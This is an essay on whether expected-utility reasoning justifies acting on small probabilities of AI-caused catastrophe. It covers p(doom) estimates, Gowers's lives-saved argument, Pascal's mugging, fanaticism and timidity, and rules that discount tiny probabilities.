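# Weighing Small Probabilities of AI Catastrophe by Expected Utility

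## Probabilities, stakes and expected utility

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity would never recover. Nobody can calculate how likely that is the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, but governments and donors still have to decide how much to do about it. A common way to decide is to multiply a probability by the size of the loss and compare the result with the cost of prevention. This method comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty in philosophy and economics, and the quantity it compares is called expected utility. A small probability can justify a large effort under this method if the loss is big enough, which is why it appeals to people who worry about AI and why critics suspect it would also justify unreasonable conclusions.

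In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely debate such odds. Researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), for "probability of doom", and it is only one of the numbers needed to make a decision.

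### The formula and the axioms behind it

An outcome is one of the ways things could turn out. A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is or will be the case, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

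Here A is the act and o runs through the possible outcomes. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. For AI, it is therefore not enough to agree that extinction is the worst outcome, because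 the expected utility depends on how much worse it is than the others.

The best-known argument for choosing this way comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four conditions on those preferences:

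- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, there is some mixture of A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some third prize dilutes both.

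Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So anyone who rejects expected utility has to give up one of the axioms, and there is some reason to accept each. For instance, someone with intransitive preferences will pay to make a series of trades that leaves them with the item they started with and less money.

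Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. If continuity holds for extinction too, some probability of extinction is small enough for a modest benefit to outweigh, so an expected-utility maximiser cannot hold that we should never take any risk with humanity. Independence is more disputed, because people violate it in some well-known cases without seeming foolish.

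The theorem places almost no limit on what a person values, so someone indifferent to everybody born after 2100 can satisfy the axioms as well as someone who counts future people equally. It also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed axioms from which he could derive both a person's credences and their utilities from their preferences among acts. His result shows that the credences are consistent with one another, but not that they are accurate.

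An older defence of the rule is that it gives good results in the long run. A gambler who makes the same bet thousands of times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. But extinction can happen only once, with no later rounds to recover the loss, so the argument for weighing it by expected utility has to rest on the axioms.

It is fair to ask whether the credences are worth anything. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one, so a figure like 10% seems more authoritative than it is. This describes the evidence correctly. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a different notion of probability, which is roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have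 on the evidence now available. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty. Declining to name a number does not remove this kind of risk, though a credence that is ten times too high also makes the final answer ten times too high.

### Gowers's eight million lives

In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety that his colleague Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, that would surely be worth doing, since the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 times a little over eight billion people).

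It helps to write the comparison out. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action and p₁ the probability if somebody does. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the action, in the same units. Then

EU(acting) − EU(not acting) = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Gowers's 0.001 is the risk reduction, p₀ − p₁, so the level of risk, p₀, does not separately affect the institute's value. Someone who puts extinction at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% should value the institute equally if they agree that it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The level does limit the possible reduction, since a 1% risk cannot fall by two percentage points, and it may indicate how much room there is for improvement. But a high p(doom) does not by itself justify any particular project. A 30% chance of extinction within five years, which Gowers mentions as a view that some circles would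 not find extreme, would not justify spending anything on a scheme that left the risk at 30%.

The calculation also works only if "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points. If the institute instead removed 0.1% of the existing risk, a risk of 30% would fall to 29.97%, and the expected saving would be about 2.4 million lives. From a starting risk of 1%, it would be about 80,000. The expected saving would then depend on the starting risk, so people who disagree about p(doom) would disagree about the saving by the same factor.

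Gowers offers the 0.1% as a hypothetical, and it is the hardest of the numbers to get evidence for, since nobody can compare this century with the institute to the same century without it. The conclusion can hold even if the true figure is much lower. If the reduction were a hundred thousand times smaller, the expected saving would still be about 80 lives, which many charities would consider a good result. The size of the loss also depends on a choice about whose lives to count. Gowers counts people now alive, each as one unit, so eight billion deaths are exactly eight billion times as bad as one. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future, with a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Using that figure instead of the present population multiplies the answer by more than a million without changing any beliefs about AI.

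### Percentages, millionths and 10⁻²⁰

Arguments about "small probabilities" of AI catastrophe tend to switch between very different numbers. Multiplying each by the present population shows how much they differ.

| Probability | Where such a number turns up | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Hubinger's level of risk over a decade | 800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Gowers's supposed risk reduction | 8 million |
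| 1 in 1,000,000 | A fatal crash on a long drive | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | A hypothetical risk reduction in Bostrom's paper | Less than a billionth of one death |

The last row comes from a passage in which Bostrom considers lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". If only the present population is at stake, that reduction is worth almost nothing. Bostrom makes it worth more than a billion lives by assigning a 1% chance to a future containing 10⁵² lives. This reasoning resembles Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly vast reward. A person can reject such reasoning without taking a position on a risk of 10%, or even one in a million.

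Part of the confusion arises because one person can use numbers from opposite ends of the table. Bostrom also reports that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century, from all causes, are fairly typical among those who have examined it. That range is the level of risk, while 10⁻²⁰ is a reduction in risk. The objection that worry about AI depends on minuscule probabilities therefore doesn't apply to anyone who thinks, as Gowers supposes, that the risk can be reduced by a tenth of a percentage point. It may still apply to a donor who believes the risk is 10% and whose own gift changes it by almost nothing.

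People routinely act on risks of about one in a million. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates that there were 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or about one for every million drives of 100 miles. A seat belt lowers a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%, according to an NHTSA estimate cited by the National Safety Council. Buckling up for a 100-mile drive therefore lowers the risk of death by very roughly one in two million. The figure is imprecise because the death count includes pedestrians and most of the people covered by the average were already wearing belts. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts belt use among adult front-seat passengers at 91.3%. Habit and the law account for some of that, but the law is itself a decision to act on small probabilities, which is sensible when the precaution takes two seconds.

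One objection to the seat-belt comparison is that belts protect against a larger, cumulative risk. A driver who covers 500,000 miles in a lifetime faces that one-in-a-million chance 5,000 times, which adds up to about one in 180, whereas the risk of extinction does not build up from repeated small events in this way. But efforts to prevent extinction can add up. A thousand projects that each lower its probability by one in a million would together lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, which is Gowers's figure. Rejecting every such project because its effect is too small would therefore mean forgoing the same eight million expected lives saved.

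Home insurance covers a risk that is well below 1% a year but far above one in a million. According to figures from the news service Stacker, about one insured US home in 350 had a fire or lightning claim each year from 2014 to 2018, and the average claim was $79,785. The expected loss is about $223 a year. Insurers must charge more than that to cover their expenses, so owners lose money on average by buying a policy. Mortgage lenders often require one, but buying it may well increase expected utility anyway, because losing $80,000 at once does an ordinary household far more harm than 80,000 one-dollar losses spread over many households.

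### Which catastrophe, and by when

Extinction and existential catastrophe are different events. Bostrom's term covers human extinction and three other ways of permanently losing the future: humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or might reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives concrete cases in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), including a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and a collapse after which advanced civilisation never returns. Greaves also points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into another species with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling.

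The distinction between existential catastrophe and premature extinction affects both the probability and the loss in an expected-utility calculation. On Bostrom's definition, existential catastrophe includes premature extinction, so it must be at least as probable. But it also includes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which might kill relatively few people, so multiplying its probability by eight billion does not give expected deaths. There is also no agreement on how bad extinction would be beyond the deaths themselves. Greaves notes that premature extinction naturally comes out as enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but this is much less clear on views based on effects on particular people.

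Published figures often leave out the exact event or the deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reported, which could mean almost any of Bostrom's four classes or something milder. In the line that introduces *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50% but gives no deadline. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030". If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4%. Someone choosing between a safety programme that produces results in three years and another that needs eight would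 want to know which deadline was meant.

We can't assign a loss L to a p(doom) estimate that doesn't define doom, and if the estimate has no date, we can't tell whether an action would come in time. It also helps to know whether the estimate already allows for the precautions people are likely to take. If it does, it may include the effect of the action being evaluated, in which case it isn't p₀, the probability without that action.

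### What an assessment has to settle

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. An assessment of the probability has to state what must happen for AI to cause the catastrophe, how likely each step is, and which steps the proposed action would make less likely. It then needs a value for the loss, and has to say whether that value covers only people now alive.

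The other half of Chappell's question is about the decision rule. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. At least three apply directly to an unprecedented catastrophe with astronomical losses.

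The cost of acting, C, is easy to overlook when L is so large. Besides spending money, slowing AI down would delay any medicines and income it was going to bring, and some of the people who would have benefited will die before they arrive. An action meant to reduce the risk can also increase it, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer. In that case p₁ is higher than p₀, and the large L that made the action look worthwhile counts against it.

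## What happens when tiny probabilities meet enormous stakes

Under expected utility, no probability is too small to count. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize is worth a trillionth of the prize's value, so if that value has no upper limit, the chance can be worth more than everything a person owns. To judge whether the case for AI safety rests on this kind of reasoning, it helps to see what it implies and what must be given up to avoid that conclusion.

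### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised and named the Pascal's mugging thought experiment in a 2007 blog post. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, the original mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that someone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail need not pay. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger offers a reward instead, so this commitment no longer protects the victim. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for double the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, and the mugger keeps improving the offer and eventually claims to have magic powers.

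Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10¹⁶. An offer of 10¹⁸ extra happy days is then worth 100 days in expectation. If Pascal were a thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could add three zeros to the offer. Pascal should hand over the wallet whenever p × V is greater than c, where p is his credence, V the promised reward and c the value of the wallet. For any p above zero, the mugger can find a V larger than c/p, unless utility has a ceiling or Pascal refuses to count very small probabilities.

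Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If a promise of ten times the reward is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, then the expected value, p × V, never rises, however much the mugger promises. This seems a good answer to the mugger, who has offered no more evidence for the large promise than for the small one. But it doesn't help someone who really does have a tiny chance of achieving something vast, so philosophers usually fix the probability and ask about that case directly.

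The view that the long shot can always win is called fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), defines it roughly as follows:

For every probability ε > 0 and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a probability ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

V can depend on ε, so a fanatic may turn down any particular long shot and still hold that a larger prize would have made it worth taking. The prize is always finite, unlike the eternal life in Pascal's wager. If value has no upper limit and we rank options by expected value, fanaticism follows, because any V above v/ε is enough.

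In the negative version, a person accepts a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a much greater one. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) begins with a mild example. Kayla has a cough that is very likely an allergy but could be COVID, so she skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there. She gives up something that matters, probably for nothing, and most people would think she chose well. Spending money to prevent an AI catastrophe has the same structure. The question is whether such choices remain sensible as the probability shrinks towards zero and the possible loss grows.

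### The devil's fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

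| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | Just under 50% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | Just under one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 in 10²² |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts all 50,000 and almost certainly dies that night. Turning down any single trade would be odd, since the prize grows tenfold and the chance of getting it falls by a thousandth of its previous value. Ending up with the last ticket when you could have kept the first would also be odd.

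The numbers are only an illustration. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good uncertain prospects are must have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there are cases in which no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop.
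- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If timidity is false, there is some standard of slightness by which a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. We can then start from any sure payoff and build a chain of prospects, each better than the one before but slightly less likely to succeed. A finite number of these drops takes us from certainty to any positive probability we choose. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, however small its probability, which is what recklessness claims.

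Timidity has strange results, even though it looks cautious. A timid theory might rank a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose we change the first prospect in small steps. The first step replaces it with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which seems much better. The second step raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such steps, the 0.1% case saves nobody, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. A timid person has to reject one of these steps, even though each saves only one fewer person in the unlikely case and ten times as many in a case 99 times as likely.

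Timidity also makes our choices depend on what exists in places we can't affect. Suppose there is a probability p that n people exist in another galaxy. Here on Earth we can create either n happy lives with a tiny probability q, or N happy lives with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. Surely the second option is better. But suppose it succeeds in exactly the circumstances in which the distant people exist, while the first succeeds only in circumstances where they don't. Counting everyone, the second option gives n + N people with probability p, and the first gives n people with probability p + q. For some values of these numbers, a timid theory implies that no increase in population makes up for the slight drop from p + q to p. The possible existence of people we can't affect would then leave us with no reason to prefer the better option.

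Recklessness also has a problem, because a reckless person can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible results. For any prize, there is a second prize such that a half chance of it is better than the first for sure. There is a third such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for sure, a fourth to go with an eighth, and so on. A single lottery can combine all these chances. The lottery is at least as good as any one of the chances in it, and each chance is better than the previous prize for certain, so whatever the person wins, they would have preferred to keep the ticket. This generalises the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem arises for all reckless theories, including those that reject expected utility.

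The problem gets worse once infinite value is a possibility. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite good must be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants reaching the limits of technology and being almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build an excellent finite utopia. But if they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless.

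A person who is unsure whether recklessness is correct may still have to be reckless. One popular approach to moral uncertainty applies expected utility to moral theories as well as to facts. Under fairly weak assumptions, a person's utility function is then a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories they find at all credible. If one of those functions has no upper bound, neither does the sum, so a person with 1% credence in a reckless theory has to be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as an objection to the approach, and I think most people would.

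The remaining option is to give up transitivity, which exposes a person to the money-losing circular trades described earlier. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do so, but they think it is fair to become more open to the idea after seeing the drawbacks of the alternatives.

### Arguments for taking the long shot

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. If people treat 1% as zero, their reaction to one in a quadrillion is weak evidence against fanaticism.

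Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns someone who rejects fanaticism, and so prefers some sure good v to a tiny probability ε of any prize, however large. This person cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, but doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. The sure good lifts the total past a given target only if the value of life in the Indus Valley left it within v of that target. The gamble, if it pays off, can make up a much larger shortfall. If the person's uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble is more likely than the sure good to reach the target, whatever the target is.

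Such an option stochastically dominates the other, and almost all decision theorists agree that this makes it better, so you must choose the gamble. But suppose archaeologists then worked out exactly how much value there was in the Indus Valley. Whatever the figure, you would go back to preferring the sure good, since adding a known constant to both options shouldn't change their order. You would know today that years of digging will lead you to prefer the sure good, yet you would still have to choose the gamble now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

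But fanatics have the same problem. Russell takes the principle behind the argument to be that if X would not be better than Y whatever you learned about some question, then X is not better than Y now. Each of the lotteries described above is better than any of its own results. If one is slightly more generous than another, it is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn its result, you have an ordinary finite prize, which is worse than the other lottery before it is played. This is true of every possible result, so fanatics break the principle too. Russell proves that anyone who accepts both the principle and stochastic dominance must reject fanaticism.

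Russell finds a similar weakness in the argument about distant galaxies, which needs some principle that unaffected places make no difference to which option is better. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let X and Y have the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome. W is better than X and better than Y, so the principle implies that W here plus an identical W in a distant galaxy is better than X here plus Y there. But suppose a fair coin links the lotteries. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, yet together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W. If only the number of lives matters, the two combinations are equally good, which contradicts the principle's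 implication that the copies of W are better.

A weaker principle, which covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts there is a good reason to believe the weaker principle that isn't also a reason to believe the stronger one. Russell's verdict on fanaticism is "I don't know", and Russell thinks every consistent view is very strange. It would be unwise to base an AI policy on either side of this dispute if the policy can be defended without taking a side.

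Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a more everyday argument. You captain the only rescue boat near two islands threatened by a volcano. You can certainly save the one person on the small island, or you can try to save the four people on the large island, with a one-in-three chance of reaching them. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each of them then has a 3 in 15 chance of surviving if you go to the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if you try for the large one, so all five should want you to try for the large island. Finding out who is where doesn't change how many people you would save or how likely you are to save them. If it doesn't matter which people survive, the large island is still the better choice.

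The same reasoning works for any chance of getting through, provided that enough people live on the large island. Even someone who thinks individuals may ignore tiny probabilities can accept it, because each person gets a better chance of living and no one has to trade a likely good for an unlikely one. The argument covers only saving lives, and it runs into difficulties when infinitely many people are in danger, which Kowalczyk tries to resolve. But saving lives is the case that matters most for extinction, at least if we count only people who already exist.

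Kowalczyk is also more sympathetic than Wilkinson to people who hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the expert's figure could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, and you can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, least of all for an event that has never happened, so even a convinced fanatic should be unsure about most real long shots.

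### Small probabilities and small differences

Most of the examples so far compare a sure good with a gamble that almost certainly yields nothing. Real choices about extinction rarely look like that. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses voting to explain why. Your candidate has a middling chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises it slightly. In the same way, catastrophe and survival both have a real chance of happening whether or not you donate to AI safety, and a good donation moves a very small amount of probability from catastrophe to survival.

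Anyone who finds fanaticism repellent will presumably dislike it here too, so Tarsney considers a general form of anti-fanaticism. It says there is some sure improvement, and some small probability p, such that you always prefer the improvement to shifting p or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Tarsney proves that anyone who satisfies this must have circular preferences, assuming only that any outcome could be a little better and that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.

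An example with three equally likely states shows how the proof works, if we pretend that one third is a small probability. The numbers are units of improvement over some starting point.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state and takes four units away from one state, a different one each time. The anti-fanatic accepts each trade because it offers a sure gain in return for a "small" probability of something much worse. After three trades, the anti-fanatic is one unit worse off in every state. If p is one in 10¹⁵, completing the circle takes about 10¹⁵ trades, and Tarsney accepts that this softens the objection. But people can suffer such losses without anyone setting out to exploit them. A society that repeatedly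 accepts a slight extra risk of catastrophe for a sure benefit can make catastrophe nearly inevitable, even if no single decision looks reckless.

This doesn't prove that fanaticism is true. Tarsney can derive only a weak form of it from the same table, and only by assuming that a rational person can rank every pair of options, which Tarsney is inclined to deny. Those who dislike fanaticism can instead adopt what Tarsney calls permissivism, the view that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. In the version Tarsney favours, a person may have no preference between a sure good and a tiny shift in probability. They can choose either, but their later choices must be consistent with their earlier ones. Someone who has made the first two trades in the table has treated the result as at least as good as the start. They must refuse the third trade, because it would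 leave them worse off than when they started. They can behave like an anti-fanatic for a very long time, but they stop before they reach a guaranteed loss.

On this view, one donor may prefer malaria nets to a tiny reduction in extinction risk and another may prefer the reverse, without either being irrational. This seems to me the most comfortable position available, though it doesn't help a donor who wants to know which to choose.

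### Is worry about AI a mugging?

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) argues that someone who reasons about extinction by expected utility can be exploited in the same way, even by a mugger who claims no magical powers. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will wipe out humanity. He says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. If the descendant buys him a pint, the vaccine will be ready in time. The descendant gives the plot a credence of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plot is real, so his credence in the whole story is one in 10¹⁵.

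The stranger then cites an estimate from the literature on existential risk, used by Bostrom, of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. A one in 10¹⁵ chance of saving them is worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early from some other cause. That still leaves a tenth of a life, an excellent return on £2, so Pascal buys the pint.

In the more worrying second half of the dialogue, the stranger points out that every action has some chance of causing or preventing extinction. Driving to one shop might mean colliding with an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that one can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, perhaps that its bright orange packaging will make some future leader more aggressive, so the risks should cancel out. But they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even the smallest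 difference outweighs every other reason for choosing a shop. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore have to consider constantly which action was least likely to cause extinction.

If we count only the people now alive, one in 10¹⁵ of eight billion lives is eight millionths of a life, so Pascal would be paying £250,000 for each life saved in expectation. Wilkinson cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets prevented a child's death for about $3,710 in 2019. Pascal should therefore refuse the pint and give the £2 to the malaria charity. The mugging succeeds only if we also count future lives, which brings the price down to £20. Gowers's sum for AI safety came to eight million lives without counting anyone not yet born, so a person can refuse the pint on these grounds and still accept his argument.

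The two cases also differ in their evidence. Pascal made up his figure of one in 10¹⁵ and could not tell if it were a thousand times too high. People disagree about whether the risk from AI is 1% or 50%, but both figures are far higher than the probability of the stranger's plot.

Defenders of work on existential risk often compare it with voting. According to the EA Forum's entry, the case for such work is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which nobody calls a Pascal's mugging. Suppose your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people. Your vote then has an expected value of $5,000 to your fellow citizens, so voting is a reasonable way to spend an hour. One-in-a-million chances also justify wearing seat belts, as we have seen. If we dismissed every action with a small chance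 of making a difference, we would have to dismiss voting and seat belts too.

The comparison with voting is a good answer to the claim that small probabilities never matter, but a weaker defence of any particular project. We know that officials count votes, that a vote for a candidate can't make that candidate lose under ordinary rules, and roughly how close elections tend to be. We don't know how much a given piece of AI safety research lowers the risk, or even whether it raises the risk instead. A donor therefore needs evidence about a project's effect that a voter can take for granted about a vote.

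Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the level of risk with the difference that one person can make to it. A government facing a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, or even a 0.1% one, is not in anything like Pascal's position. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10¹⁵ is right to treat the argument as a Pascal's mugging, but few people who have looked at the question hold that view. One donor's money has only a tiny chance of making the difference, but the same is true of one vote in a national election.

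Suppose, using made-up but moderate figures, that a $1 billion programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, as in Gowers's example, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 gift then lowers the risk by one in a billion. In expectation, this saves eight people now alive at $125 each, which is far better than malaria nets. If the programme is a hundred times less effective, the same gift saves 0.08 of a life in expectation, at $12,500 per life, and the nets are the better choice. The result depends on how well the programme works, and the calculation requires neither fanaticism nor an astronomical future. A donor who relies on a large enough number of future lives instead of asking whether the programme works is reasoning much as Pascal did in the pub.

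Tarsney adds that if history is very sensitive to small changes, any choice, whether a donor's or a shopper's, may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. Only the difference between the two chances would matter for the decision. The shopper has no evidence about which is larger. A donor to AI safety is in a better position only if there is some reason to think the work helps more often than it harms.

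## Decision rules that depart from expected utility

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or cut a 10% risk of human extinction by one in a million, to 9.9999%. With eight billion people alive, the cut saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so anyone who maximises expected lives saved will choose it. (If extinction would also kill the 1,000, saving them counts as about 900 lives in expectation, which doesn't change the choice.) Many people would still rather save the 1,000, and several decision rules would justify that preference. Some rules ignore small probabilities or cap the value of outcomes. Others give bad outcomes extra weight or use a range of probabilities instead of one.

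### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest alternative is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Tarsney traces the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. According to Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Nicholas Smith defends a weaker version, in which a rational person may ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't have to.

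With a threshold of one in 100,000, the donor ignores a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and saves the 1,000. But suppose a foundation is considering a thousand such projects, whose effects add up to Gowers's one in a thousand. That chance is well above the threshold, and the projects together save eight million lives in expectation, compared with one million for a thousand copies of the sure option. The foundation should therefore fund the whole package, even though it should reject each project considered alone. Eleven projects are enough to pass the threshold. A grant committee could get either answer for the same projects by choosing whether to vote on them singly or together.

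If a donor should always consider the largest group to which a choice belongs, such as everything the world spends on AI safety, then hardly anything falls below the threshold, and the rule no longer gives the donor a reason to save the 1,000.

How we group outcomes also matters. A 10% risk of extinction combines many narrower risks, which differ in cause, month and place of origin. If we divide it finely enough, each piece falls below one in 100,000, and a person who ignores every piece will treat extinction as impossible. We can avoid this by ordering the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends, say the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%. Tarsney calls this tail discounting. Under this rule, it doesn't matter how finely we divide the outcomes, but the rule no longer favours the 1,000 lives. Extinction takes up the worst 10% of the range, far more than the rule ignores,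 so the cut in risk is still worth 8,000 lives.

Tarsney also constructs a rule, called quantile discounting, that does choose to save the 1,000 lives. It compares the two lines of outcomes point by point. The sure rescue is better everywhere except on a stretch one millionth of the line's length, where the other option leads to survival and the rescue leads to extinction. If the rule ignores stretches that short, it chooses the rescue however many lives would be lost to extinction. But it also leads to the kind of circular preferences described earlier.

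Kaczmarek proposes that a rational person may ignore an outcome for being outlandish, but not merely for being improbable. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only on models of the world in which the person has very little combined credence. In one of his cases, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In another, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children offers to release it in return for your change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, many people would accept only the warlord's. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, whereas interdimensional magic would overturn it.

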